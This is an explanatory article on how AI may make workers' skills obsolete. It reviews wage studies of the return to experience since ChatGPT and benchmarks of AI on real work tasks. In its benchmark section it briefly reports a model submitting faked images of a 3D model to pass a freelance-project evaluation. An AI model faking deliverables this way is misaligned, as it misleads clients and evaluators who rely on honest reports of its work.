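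Graduates also leave the fast-changing jobs. At age 26, 59% of computer science and engineering majors work in computing or engineering, but only 41% do at age 50. Almost all of the difference comes from moves into management outside STEM. Deming and Noray interpret this as people escaping obsolescence, which fits their model, but a move into general management is often a promotion, and firms would promote some engineers even if engineering never changed. Social science majors don't move to slower-changing jobs as they get older, which supports Deming and Noray's interpretation.

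The most able people seem to gain least from staying in a technical field. Among graduates who scored one standard deviation above average on an aptitude test, STEM majors were about 17 percentage points ahead in pay at age 23, but other majors had caught up by age 34. This fits Deming and Noray's model, in which fast learners gain more in careers that change slowly. However, the estimate behind the comparison is only marginally significant.

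### The computer boom of the 1980s

If obsolescence flattens pay curves, they should flatten most when technology changes fastest. To test this, Deming and Noray calculated skill turnover for five-year periods from 1973 to 1998, using job advertisements that other researchers had collected from the *New York Times*, the *Wall Street Journal* and the *Boston Globe*.

Turnover in STEM jobs more than doubled between the mid-1970s and the early 1980s, when IBM launched its personal computer. It rose again in the later 1980s and fell in the 1990s. In other jobs it hardly changed. They then compared the pay of STEM workers aged 23 to 26 with that of older STEM workers, allowing for the normal difference in pay between ages:

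| Period | Extra pay of young STEM workers |
|---|---|
| 1974–78 | about 0 |
| 1979–83 | 18% |
| 1983–88 | 24% |
| 1989–93 | 16% |
| 1994–98 | 8% |

The timing matches well, and young workers in other occupations show no such pattern. But there are only five periods, and a hiring boom could produce the same result. Young STEM workers were also very well paid in 1999–2003, around the internet boom, but there are no turnover figures for those years to compare.

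Older STEM workers' pay lead over workers outside STEM changed little from the 1970s onwards. So the young may have pulled ahead because employers paid more for new skills rather than less for old ones. Or older workers' skills may have lost value, and they made up for it by learning, as the Flash programmers did. Pay data alone can't distinguish these explanations.

### Schooling that goes out of date

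Neuman and Weiss had earlier looked for obsolescence by adding a term to the Mincer equation. Walter and Lee (2022), in *How Susceptible are Skills to Obsolescence?*, write a version of it as:

ln(pay) = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × schooling + *b*₂ × experience + *b*₃ × experience² + *c* × schooling × experience

If *c* is negative, schooling adds less to pay the longer ago it was. With *b*₁ = 0.10 and *c* = −0.002, a year of schooling adds about 10% to pay just after graduation, 8% after ten years and 6% after twenty.

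This approach assumes that ageing affects everyone, while outdated schooling lowers earnings more for people with more schooling. In *On the effects of schooling vintage on experience-earnings profiles*, Neuman and Weiss applied it to the 1983 Israeli census. Pay peaked earlier in the careers of more educated workers, and this effect was stronger in high-technology industries than in low-technology ones. Ageing alone gives no obvious reason for the difference between industries, which strengthens the evidence for obsolescence. But like Rosen, they had only one census, so older graduates may earn less because their schooling was worse to begin with.

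Walter and Lee used the same approach on a German survey that followed people from 1984 to 2017. They estimated annual depreciation of 1.2% for university degrees, 1.1% for vocational training and 1.4% for higher vocational training. These rates are losses in percentage points of pay, so they are not comparable with Rosen's 10% and 15%. If a degree adds 40% to pay and that premium falls by 1.2 points a year, the degree loses about 3% of its initial value each year.

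Other estimates that Walter and Lee collected range from 0.4% a year for schooling in Spain in 2002 to between 11% and 17% in Britain and the Netherlands. Walter and Lee attribute most of the variation to differences in methods, periods and data. Until researchers agree on a method, a change in the estimate from one study to the next is weak evidence about whether obsolescence is speeding up.

### Teachers on a waiting list

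Pay can also fall behind because people have stopped using their skills. *Human Capital Depreciation and Returns to Experience* (Dinerstein, Megalokonomou and Yannelis, 2020) measured this kind of skill loss among teachers in Greece, using their students' exam results rather than pay.

Greece used to guarantee education graduates a job in a public school, but it had too few jobs, so graduates joined a waiting list ordered by degree date. Within a month, that date depended on chance events such as the timing of an oral exam or a delay in entering a grade, so similar teachers waited for different lengths of time. Being at the back of the list instead of the front added about a year and a half to the wait.

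In 22 schools, each extra year a teacher had spent without a formal teaching job lowered students' scores by 0.05 standard deviations. It also lowered their chance of getting into university, which averaged 67%, by 1.8 percentage points.

These losses combine what teachers forgot while waiting with what they would have learned by teaching. To separate the two, Dinerstein and colleagues used results for school districts across the country. The combined loss there was 0.068 standard deviations per class. When they compared teachers with equal teaching experience but different waits, the loss was 0.044. Their model treats this as a fall in the logarithm of a teacher's skill, which gives a depreciation rate of

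1 − e^(−0.044) = 0.043

or 4.3% a year. A year of teaching adds 6.8%, so a teacher who works all year gains 2.5% overall.

The 4.3% estimate depends on how the model converts exam scores into skill, and its margin of error runs from about 0.6% to 8%. The estimate for more experienced teachers was 17.2%, but it was so imprecise that the true loss could be zero.

The Greek study measures atrophy. The curriculum and teaching technology stayed the same, so the skills that teachers lost were still the ones schools needed. The disuse was not complete, because about half of the teachers in a separate survey had given private lessons while they waited. Pay data would not have shown the loss, since Greek schools did not pay teachers according to how well they taught.

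### Actual and potential experience

Atrophy can look like obsolescence in pay data because many surveys don't record how long people have worked. Researchers instead use potential experience, which Rubinstein and Weiss calculate as age minus years of schooling minus six. This measure counts time spent unemployed, on parental leave or ill as work experience.

Suppose two teachers left university ten years ago and their skills changed at the Greek rates. One has worked throughout, gaining 2.5% a year, and is now 28% more skilled. The other gained at the same rate for eight years but lost 4.3% in each of two years out of work, and is now only 12% more skilled. Both have ten years of potential experience. If their pay reflected their skill, a researcher who saw a growing share of careers like the second teacher's would find that the return to experience had fallen, even though employers valued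 the skills as much as ever.

The gap between potential and actual experience can be large. The temporary teachers in the individual part of the Greek study had an average of 15 years of potential experience, but only 19% had taught for more than four years.

### Age, year and cohort

Any two of experience, the current year and the year someone left school determine the third, so their effects cannot be separated without further assumptions. Suppose pay rises by 3% with each year of experience and depends on nothing else. The data would look the same if pay rose by 2% with each year of experience and by 1% with each calendar year, while each new cohort of school-leavers earned 1% less than the one before.

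Comparing people of different ages in one year therefore gives different results from following the same people over time. Rubinstein and Weiss show this for American men who left high school and started work in the early 1970s. These men's pay hardly grew after the first ten years, because pay fell for high school graduates at every level of experience between 1970 and 2000.

The fall may well have been obsolescence, since employers were paying less for what these men knew. But it affected beginners and experienced workers alike, so comparing the two groups in a single year would miss much of it. The return to experience can be used to detect obsolescence only if workers at some levels of experience lose more than others.

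Deming and Noray's main results also have the cohort problem. The 50-year-olds in their survey graduated in the 1980s and the 24-year-olds around 2010. If computer science degrees became more valuable between those dates, the older graduates' lead may never have been as large as 45%. Two other surveys, which began in 1973 and 1993, also show STEM jobs paying their largest premium to the young, so one unusual cohort is less likely to explain the result.

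Cohort size also affects the wage return to experience. In *Human Capital, Technology, and the Wage Structure*, Mincer attributes an earlier steepening of American pay curves partly to the changing numbers of younger and older workers, and partly to a rise in the value of skills, including those learned on the job. When many young people start work at once, competition between them can hold down starting pay, which makes experience look more valuable. When a smaller cohort follows, the curve can flatten again even if no skill has lost value.

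### Who stays and who moves

A pay curve for an occupation includes only the people who still work in it. Suppose a firm has ten engineers, five earning $120,000 and five earning $80,000. If three of the better-paid engineers become managers, the engineers' average pay falls from $100,000 to about $91,000, although nobody has taken a pay cut.

Deming and Noray find that graduates in other subjects who work in STEM jobs start with a pay lead of nearly 40%, which halves within a decade. Part of this decline could be due to who leaves, because the most able people are the most likely to leave STEM jobs, so those who remain are a less able group than those who started. Comparing people by college major avoids this problem, because graduates stay in the comparison wherever they work. But that comparison measures how well engineers' careers turned out, including any skills they learned elsewhere,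 rather than what employers pay for engineering.

Pay also rises for reasons that have little to do with skill. Rubinstein and Weiss find that young workers gain a lot from changing employers, as they find jobs that suit them better. Employers also learn over time which workers are good and promote them. If people changed jobs less often, the pay curve would flatten even if they learned as much as before and their skills kept their value.

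Obsolescence can also steepen the curve if the skills that lose value are the ones beginners depend on. In the earlier example of codified and tacit knowledge, the experienced worker was worth twice as much as the beginner before AI and two and a half times as much after it. If pay changed to match, the return to experience would rise, even though the textbook knowledge of both workers had become partly obsolete.

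## The return to experience since 2022

If AI lowers the value of textbook knowledge and raises that of judgement, pay should now rise more steeply with experience in the occupations it affects. Levy Yeyati, Judzik and Barbiero (2026), in *Practice Makes Perfect*, looked for this in American pay data and found a steeper rise in roughly the first half of a career and a flatter one after that. Findings from other studies since 2022 differ on whether pay has changed much, and some suggest that the steeper rise comes from lower pay for beginners.

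### How AI could change the price of experience

Levy Yeyati and colleagues use years of schooling as a rough measure of codified knowledge and years of work as a rough measure of tacit knowledge. In their model, AI adds codified knowledge to the worker's own. If a worker brings 10 units of codified knowledge to a job, one more unit from extra schooling increases the total by 10%. If AI supplies another 10 units, the same schooling increases the total by only 5%, so employers pay less for it, even if the worker produces more than before.

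The value of tacit knowledge depends on how it combines with codified knowledge. Levy Yeyati and colleagues assume that each makes the other more useful. For example, a lawyer who can get twenty draft contracts in a minute has more use for the judgement to pick the right one. People acquire that judgement fastest when they are new to a job, so a rise in its price increases the return to experience most in the early years.

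Some of what people learn at work is tied to particular tools and procedures, and it loses value when AI changes how the work is done. The change in the return to one more year of experience is then

(rise in the price of tacit knowledge × tacit knowledge learned that year) − (loss on old routines × routines learned that year)

The first part shrinks as learning slows. If the second part doesn't, the return rises for people early in their careers and can fall for people later on. The pay data can't show whether this mechanism is correct, because they don't directly measure either kind of knowledge.

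### What happened to pay

Levy Yeyati and colleagues used data from January 2018 to June 2026 from the Current Population Survey, which asks each household about earnings in its fourth and eighth monthly interviews. They ranked occupations by Felten and colleagues' ability scores, which predate ChatGPT, and compared the top quarter with the bottom quarter, about 316,000 answers in all. The top quarter includes software developers, accountants and secretaries, and the bottom quarter includes truck drivers, cleaners and waiters.

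They fitted a version of the Mincer equation in which the returns to schooling and experience can differ between exposed and other occupations and can change in November 2022. Each result is the change in a return in exposed occupations minus the change in the same return in the others. A slump that lowered everyone's pay in exposed occupations by the same percentage would not affect these results.

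Among people in the same AI-exposed occupation, each additional year of schooling was associated with 7.5 log points more pay before ChatGPT and 6.9 afterwards (a log point is about 1%). In the least exposed occupations, the figure was 1.7 in both periods. The return to schooling in exposed occupations therefore fell by 0.55 log points relative to the least exposed ones.

The return to a year of experience rose by 0.26 log points for people with three years of potential experience. It hardly changed at fifteen years and fell by 0.12 at twenty-five.

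### The crossing point at 18 years

Because the equation uses experience and its square, the change in the return follows a straight line. It falls from 0.26 log points at three years of experience to −0.12 at twenty-five, a drop of 0.38, or about 0.0173 a year. At that rate it reaches zero 0.26 / 0.0173 = 15 years after the three-year point, at 18 years of experience.

The return to experience is the slope of the pay curve, which became steeper for workers with less than 18 years' experience and flatter for those with more. This does not show that the first group gained from AI and the second lost, because whether pay rose or fell also depends on the height of the curve.

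Levy Yeyati and colleagues estimate that a graduate with 16 years of schooling and 15 years of experience in an exposed occupation earned 3.2 log points less than the pay of the comparison group would have predicted. Adding up the changes in slope on either side of that point gives the effect for other graduates:

| Years of potential experience | Change in the return to one more year (log points) | Change in a graduate's pay (log points) |
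|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.31 | −5.9 |
| 3 | +0.26 | −5.0 |
| 15 | +0.05 | −3.2 |
| 18 | 0 | −3.1 |
| 25 | −0.12 | −3.5 |
| 35 | −0.29 | −5.5 |

By this calculation, graduates at every stage lost ground, and those near the crossing point lost least. The return to early-career experience rose because people with no experience fell furthest behind. New graduates' relative pay fell by nearly 6%, so Levy Yeyati and colleagues' description of the curve as rotating "in favour of" early-career workers seems misleading. The figures for the start and end of a career are the least certain because they depend most on the shape of the equation. The slump in office hiring may also explain part of the overall drop in pay, because the design removes its effect from the slopes but not from the level.

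### How far to trust the estimates

The result depends on which exposure score defines the groups. With Eloundou and colleagues' scores, the return to schooling still fell, by 0.42 log points, but the rise in the early-career return shrank to 0.06, which could easily be chance. Levy Yeyati and colleagues also rebuilt the ability scores from single AI applications. The return to schooling fell by 0.70 when they used exposure to image generation, and by 0.14, which could be chance, when they used exposure to language modelling. If chatbots made textbook knowledge less valuable, one would expect the larger fall with language modelling.

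The evidence is weakest for the late-career fall. The return at twenty-five years of experience was already changing somewhat before ChatGPT, so Levy Yeyati and colleagues put less weight on it. When they replaced the squared term with more flexible curves, the fall at twenty-five years ranged from 0.03 to 0.11, and the crossing point ranged from 13 to 19 years. All the curves show a fall by thirty-five years.

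The survey also changed how it records very high earnings. Until March 2023, the Census Bureau replaced weekly earnings above $2,884.61 with that figure. In April 2023, five months after ChatGPT's release, it began replacing them with an average for the top earners, which is higher. The change affects 11.5% of answers in exposed occupations and 0.7% in the others. Absawy (2026), whom Levy Yeyati and colleagues cite, used the same survey and found that the return to education had risen.

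Levy Yeyati and colleagues treat these answers as minimums, not exact amounts. When they took the bureau's new figures at face value, the fall in the return to schooling almost vanished (0.09), but the changes in the return to experience remained. When they applied the old cap to every month, the fall in the return to schooling was 0.53, close to the main estimate. The second test is fairer because it applies the same cap to both periods.

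### Where experience already paid well

In *AI is simultaneously aiding and replacing workers, wage data suggest* (February 2026), Davis, an economist at the Dallas Fed, calculated an experience premium for each of 205 occupations. The premium is the percentage gap between government estimates of pay for entry-level and experienced workers. The median premium was 40%. Fast-food cooks had a premium below 10%, and lawyers and credit analysts had one above 100%.

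Across all the occupations, exposure had no relationship with wage growth since late 2022. Davis then let the effect of exposure vary with the experience premium:

| Experience premium | Wage growth with exposure one standard deviation higher |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.28 percentage points lower |
| 40% (median) | 0.05 points lower, within chance |
| 90th percentile of occupations | 0.2 points higher |

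Davis argues that a low experience premium means the job needs little tacit knowledge, so AI can replace experienced staff as easily as it can replace beginners. Where the premium is high, AI replaces only the beginners' part of the work and makes experienced staff more productive.

Davis finds that average pay grew faster in exposed occupations where experience already paid well, and concludes that returns to experience are rising in exposed occupations. The analysis doesn't measure those returns, and a change in the mix of workers could produce much of the pattern. Suppose beginners earn $50,000 and firms cut them from 20% of staff to 15%. If experienced staff earn $100,000, average pay rises from $90,000 to $92,500, or 2.8%. If they earn $70,000, it rises by 1.5%, and if they earn $50,000, it doesn't rise at all. Having fewer beginners can't explain why pay growth was lower in exposed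 occupations where experience earned no premium, so that finding is the better evidence that AI has reduced what some skills are worth.

The type of task automated may matter as much as the type of worker. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) reports Autor and Thompson's finding that automating a job's expert tasks opens it to more people and lowers its pay, while automating its simpler tasks does the reverse. It also cites Klein Teeselink and Carey's study of job advertisements in 39 countries, which found that pay rose slightly in the two and a half years after ChatGPT's release in jobs where AI could do the lower-skill tasks.

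### Lower pay for junior staff, or no change

*The Wage Effects of Generative AI* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2026) reports the largest falls in pay. It compares occupations at the 90th percentile of exposure to AI with those at the 10th, in industries such as finance, information and professional services. In a government survey of employers, median hourly pay in the more exposed occupations was 4.9% lower by 2025 than the trend in the less exposed ones implied, with no detectable change in employment. The size of this estimate depends on how the study weights occupations to make the two groups comparable. Without weighting, the average effect is about a quarter as large.

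Azar and colleagues also used data from Revelio, a company that assembles career histories from online profiles. By 2026, advertised pay was 8.7% lower in the more exposed jobs and starting pay was 10.8% lower. The advertised figure is more direct, because Revelio estimates most starting salaries from advertisements, visa applications and self-reported pay. They compared occupations within the same firm and year, and the result barely changed when they controlled for recruits' education, experience, sex and race. Starting pay fell 7.5% for junior positions, 3.2% for mid-level ones and 1.8% for senior ones, though the senior decline could be due to chance.

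Pay fell among junior staff of all ages, and the largest estimated fall was among those over 40. This suggests another possible explanation for the late-career fall that Levy Yeyati and colleagues found. Their data count a 45-year-old in a junior post as a worker with long experience, so falling pay in such posts could flatten the end of the curve even if senior experts' knowledge had kept its value.

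A drop of 7.5% for junior staff is hard to reconcile with payroll records, in which Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no such gap among young recruits. Base pay for people who stayed with the same employer grew slightly more slowly in exposed jobs, but this was true at all ages. Among older recruits, starting pay rose slightly faster in exposed jobs. The two studies cover different firms and industries, and comparing jobs within a firm may reveal falls that an economy-wide comparison hides. But payroll salaries are better data than salaries estimated by a model, so the size of the fall in starting pay remains in doubt.

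Azar and colleagues also found that workers in the more exposed jobs had become less likely to move straight to another employer, by 2.8 percentage points a year, or 29% of the earlier rate. A firm whose staff have fewer offers elsewhere can pay them less without losing them. Pay for a skill can therefore fall even when the skill is as useful to the employer as before. That pay could recover once firms compete for staff again, whereas pay for metal typesetting could not recover in this way.

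### When a rising return misleads

The return to experience compares the pay of experienced workers with that of beginners, so it can rise even when experienced workers earn less. Suppose a firm exposed to AI pays junior staff $50,000 and senior staff $110,000, so that seniors earn 120% more. If both change by the percentages Azar and colleagues estimate, junior pay drops to $46,250 and senior pay to about $108,000, and seniors then earn 134% more than juniors.

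The return to experience can also change when nobody's pay does. Suppose an occupation's only employers are banks, which pay beginners $70,000, and small firms, which pay them $50,000. Both pay $90,000 to people with ten years' experience.

| Beginners hired | Average beginner's pay | Gap at ten years | Return per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 by banks, 5 by small firms | $60,000 | 50% | 4.1% |
| 1 by banks, 5 by small firms | $53,333 | 69% | 5.4% |
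| 5 by banks, 1 by small firms | $66,667 | 35% | 3.0% |

In the second row, banks have nearly stopped recruiting, and the return to experience has risen by 1.3 percentage points a year, although no employer has changed a salary. In the third row, small firms have stopped recruiting instead, and the return has fallen. If banks and small firms each employed half of beginners at first, a fall in the banks' share to about 43% would be enough to widen the ten-year gap by as much as Levy Yeyati and colleagues' estimates imply. Their equation controls for occupation, state, union membership and many other factors, but not for employer, which the survey doesn't identify.

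The mix of recruits has changed. Tucker's *You're (not) Hired*, a study of government employment records, found that hiring of 22- to 24-year-olds fell immediately after ChatGPT's release in the industries and states most exposed to AI. If remote work caused part of this fall, as Lambert and Schindler argue in *The Broken Ladder* (2026), the return to experience would move in the same way as if AI had caused all of it.

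Levy Yeyati and colleagues found that the average worker in exposed occupations had become 0.3 years older relative to the comparison group, with no change in schooling. They acknowledge that they can't check for differences in ability. If firms now hire only the strongest beginners, the true rise in the early-career return is larger than the estimate. Brynjolfsson and colleagues may have seen this kind of selection among software developers, where pay for those aged 22 to 25 grew faster for a time than pay for older developers. One possible reason they give is that firms mainly cut hiring of lower-paid engineers.

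More experienced people are also applying for entry-level jobs. According to Indeed's figures in *The Capability Transfer* (2026), people with at least ten years' experience made up 30% of applicants for these jobs in May 2026, the largest group. If the occupation in the example has ten experienced workers earning an average of $90,000, and a shop manager with ten years' experience joins them for the same $50,000 as before, their average pay falls to about $86,000. The return to experience falls, although again nobody earns less.

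Researchers can rule out some of these cases by following the same people over time, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues did with staff who stayed in their jobs, or by comparing recruits to the same post in the same firm. They also need to check whether experienced workers' pay has risen. If it hasn't, a higher return to experience isn't evidence that employers value experience more.

### How long pay takes to move

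Employers can change what they offer recruits immediately, but average pay changes only as recruits replace existing staff. Azar and colleagues' figures imply that about 16% of workers in their data left their jobs each year before ChatGPT. If a firm replaced 16% of its staff each year and paid all newcomers 10% less, average pay would be 1.6% lower after one year, 3% lower after two and 4% lower after three. Fewer people now change employers, which slows the process further.

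The timing in the studies fits this. Starting pay in Azar and colleagues' data had fallen detectably by 2023, but pay for all staff in the employer survey did not fall by a statistically significant amount until 2024.

Household surveys are published quickly, but their samples are small once researchers divide them by occupation, schooling and experience. These are Levy Yeyati and colleagues' estimates for each year after ChatGPT's release, compared with the year before it. Those marked with an asterisk are larger than chance would easily explain:

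| Period | Return to schooling | Return to experience at 3 years | Return to experience at 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2022 – Oct 2023 | −0.91* | +0.29* | −0.10 |
| Nov 2023 – Oct 2024 | −0.35 | +0.35* | −0.17* |
| Nov 2024 – Oct 2025 | −0.12 | +0.26 | −0.15* |
| Nov 2025 – June 2026 | −1.01* | +0.36* | −0.19* |

The schooling estimates would have shown a sharp break in late 2023 but no change in the third year alone. The break also came suspiciously early, since most firms had barely begun to use chatbots in the first twelve months. The experience estimates are steadier, but at three years of experience each year's estimate has a margin of error of about 0.3 log points, as large as the effect. It took more than three years of data to reduce the margin to 0.2. Getting a usable estimate of a change this size in the wage return to experience takes about two to four years. A much larger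 change would show up sooner.

### If the return fell at every stage

In Levy Yeyati and colleagues' model, a higher price for tacit knowledge raises the return to experience at every stage of a career, and only the falling value of old routines lowers it. If the return fell for people with three years' experience as well as for those with twenty-five, either old routines would be losing value faster than tacit knowledge gained it, or AI would have begun to supply the tacit knowledge too. Levy Yeyati and colleagues cite one model of the second kind, Ide and Talamas (2025), in which AI that assists people helps the least knowledgeable most. If knowledge grows with experience, that would flatten the whole curve of pay against experience.

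A flatter curve could also mean that beginners gained and nobody else lost. In a customer support trial described in *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*, AI-generated scripts raised the number of calls resolved per hour by 14%, with larger gains for less skilled workers. If firms paid beginners more as a result and experts the same, the return to experience would fall even though experts' skills were worth as much as before. *Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing* (2026) describes a case in which highly skilled workers' pay falls because AI lets less skilled people do work once reserved for them. It finds a pay penalty for exposed jobs in Beijing and attributes part of it to this effect and part to more people competing for the same jobs. To tell these cases apart, researchers need to know whether beginners' pay rose or experienced workers'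 pay fell.

The return to experience would still not show a loss that affected every career stage equally, as the fall in American high school graduates' pay after 1970 largely did.

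## Benchmarks that test AI on real work tasks

A skill can lose value years before pay reflects it. A benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, can show within weeks of a model's release that AI has become better at the work. It measures only capability, the first step toward lower pay. Three benchmarks use tasks close to paid work, and they have given very different impressions of the same models' abilities.

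### Task length in human hours

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures what a model can do by its time horizon, the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate. Task length is the time a skilled person needs, not how long the model runs.

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, at three seconds, is to pick the shell script out of four file names. One of the longest, at eight hours, is to speed up a program that tests trading strategies. They timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks and averaged the attempts that succeeded. They then ran each model about eight times on every task and fitted a curve to its successes and failures:

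chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *t* is the task's length in human time, *h* is the model's horizon, and *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve gives an 80% chance.

The best model in the first results was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a horizon of 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%, according to *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). Those two figures imply a *β* of almost exactly 1, which gives this curve:

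| Time a skilled person needs | Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 80% |
| 59 minutes | 50% |
| 2 hours | 33% |
| 4 hours | 20% |
| 8 hours | 11% |

Kwa and colleagues found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and that the 80% horizon was generally four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. METR's latest results are in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published on November 20. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows tenfold a year, compared with 3.3-fold at the earlier rate. If the 80% horizon is still four to six times shorter, a model with a one-week 50% horizon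 succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks of seven to ten hours.

The latest horizons are rough because METR has few tasks that long. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the set to 228 tasks and raised the number estimated to take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Even with that set, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours. In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on only five tasks, most of them long and hard. The November tasks are longer, but for most of them METR estimated how long they take humans instead of measuring it.

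The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the figures while allowing for errors in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But if the people METR timed were consistently fast or slow by about as much as individuals differ, every horizon would be wrong by a factor of 2.3. Counting the people who failed a task, whom METR leaves out, would raise horizons by 28–47%.

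Multiplying the time a task takes humans by the same factor does not always make it harder for AI by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) estimated the relation between human time and difficulty from data on 26 models, rather than assuming it. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so it increased much less from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases in time.

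A model with a two-hour horizon may always complete some two-hour tasks and never complete others, rather than having an even chance on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, whose horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, always completed about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, never completed another third, and sometimes completed the rest. The horizon averages over these differences, but they matter for the value of skills because employers could stop paying people for the first group of tasks long before the second.

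### Blind comparison with professionals

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) goes well beyond software, covering 44 occupations from the nine sectors that contribute most to American GDP. People with an average of 14 years' experience in those occupations built tasks from their own work. Other professionals then judged whether the AI's result or a human expert's was better, or whether they were equally good, without knowing which was which.

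The usual GDPval score is the share of comparisons that the AI wins or ties. In the first results, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied just under half. In March 2026, OpenAI reported 83% for GPT-5.4. According to EconoTimes (2026), OpenAI gave no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra, so its newest models are harder to place on this scale than on METR's.

Because ties count as successes, an AI that scores 50% doesn't quite match the experts. If two equally good accountants did the same tasks and judges saw no difference in 20% of cases, each accountant would win 40%, tie 20%, and score 60%. The judges compared two finished results, and the score doesn't measure how bad the AI's losing ones were. A slightly duller presentation and a tax return with a serious error count the same, so a score of 83% doesn't mean that a firm could hand over 83% of the work.

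The benchmark is also too small to rank occupations by how close AI is to matching their workers. OpenAI made 220 tasks public, five for each occupation. If a model truly wins or ties half the time, its score on five tasks has a typical error of 22 percentage points from chance alone, compared with about 3 points on all 220. Judging whether AI has caught up with paralegals, for example, would take many more tasks.

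### Paid projects a client would accept

The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, is a harder test. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents whole projects that freelancers had already done for money. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, the 240 projects come from 358 freelancers on Upwork and cover 23 fields, including 3D modelling, architecture, video, audio and data analysis. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours, and the mean was 28.9 hours. Together the projects were worth over $144,000, or about $600 each.

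An agent gets the client's brief and input files and has to deliver everything the client asked for. People then compare its work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

When the benchmark launched in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, passed 2.5% of the projects. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 (8.3%) and GPT-5.5 (6.3%). Fable 5 attempted only 218 projects because American export controls interrupted the test, but it would still have scored 14.6% if it had failed all the projects it did not attempt.

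Better models may not account for the whole rise. The July agents worked in a loop with a second agent, which inspected each result as a demanding client would and sent it back for changes. Fable 5 also had up to $150 to spend on each project, while the others had $50. Still, an employer would use the best set-up available, so the combined effect of model and set-up is the relevant measure of how close AI is to doing the work.

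### Why the same models look so different

Claude Opus 4.6 completed 10 of the 240 projects in the Remote Labor Index (4.17%). The median project takes 11.5 hours, and the model had a horizon of about 12 hours on METR's tasks, which might suggest a completion rate of about half.

| | Time horizon | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work tested | Software, machine learning, cybersecurity | Single pieces of work from 44 occupations | Whole freelance projects in 23 fields |
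| Who decides | Mostly a program that checks the result | Professionals who compare it blind with an expert's | People who ask if a client would accept it |
| First published score | 59 minutes | Just under half won or tied | 2.5% |
| Recent score | About a working week (November 2026) | 83% won or tied (March 2026) | 16.1% (July 2026) |

Much of the difference comes from the kind of work. AI companies improve their models partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for results that pass a check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that this works well in coding and mathematics, where a computer can do the checking, and less well where success is vague or slow to appear. METR's original tasks all have an automatic check, but nobody can write one for a good animation. In the Remote Labor Index, the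 time a project took humans did not predict how hard it was for AI, so the link between human time and AI difficulty that underlies METR's curve seems to be a feature of software rather than of work in general.

The benchmarks also differ in what they count as success. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that software project maintainers rejected half of the AI-written changes that had passed SWE-bench, an automatic coding test. The code worked, but it was poorly written or broke the project's conventions. In the Remote Labor Index, one bad file can make a whole project fail. If a client wants five files and the agent has an independent 70% chance of getting each one right, all five will be right only 17% of the time. A GDPval judge might still prefer the AI's version of that project if the expert's version also had faults.

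Replacing human judges with AI would make the Remote Labor Index look more like the other two benchmarks. When the Center for AI Safety tried it, the AI judges ranked the models roughly correctly but gave Opus 4.8 about 2.5 times the score that human judges did, and GPT-5.5 almost three times, or near 19% instead of 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted faked images of its 3D model, and a judge could discover the faking only by opening the 3D file. OpenAI's automatic grader for GDPval may have the same weakness with files that take specialist software to inspect.

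The three scores can also disagree about how fast AI is improving when the improvement is the same. Suppose METR's curve held for all work, with *β* equal to 1, and a model's horizon kept doubling:

| Horizon | Success on 1-hour tasks | Success on 40-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 50% | 2% |
| 2 hours | 67% | 5% |
| 4 hours | 80% | 9% |
| 8 hours | 89% | 17% |
| 16 hours | 94% | 29% |

Because the horizon grows exponentially, a benchmark of one-hour tasks would show progress slowing down, while one of 40-hour tasks would show low scores that keep nearly doubling. Patwardhan and colleagues report roughly linear improvement on GDPval, and the best score on the Remote Labor Index rose more than sixfold in under nine months. Both results could reflect the same trend. Whether AI progress appears exponential or appears to have levelled off therefore depends partly on how hard the tasks are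 and whether the scale has a ceiling.

### Right once and right every time

An employer who relies on AI without checking its work needs it to be right almost every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a benchmark from Google, tests this with 544 questions that people find easy. The questions come in 136 groups of four, with only small differences within each group. Given several tries, the 18 models could solve nearly all the questions, but their answers were often inconsistent when a question was repeated or slightly changed.

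A model that gets a question right 90% of the time has a 99.99% chance of solving it at least once in four tries, but only a 66% chance of getting it right all four times. In the benchmark, the models were inconsistent mostly in basic visual perception, where letting them reason for longer helped little. This weakness matters beyond picture puzzles because plenty of office work involves reading charts, scanned forms or screens.

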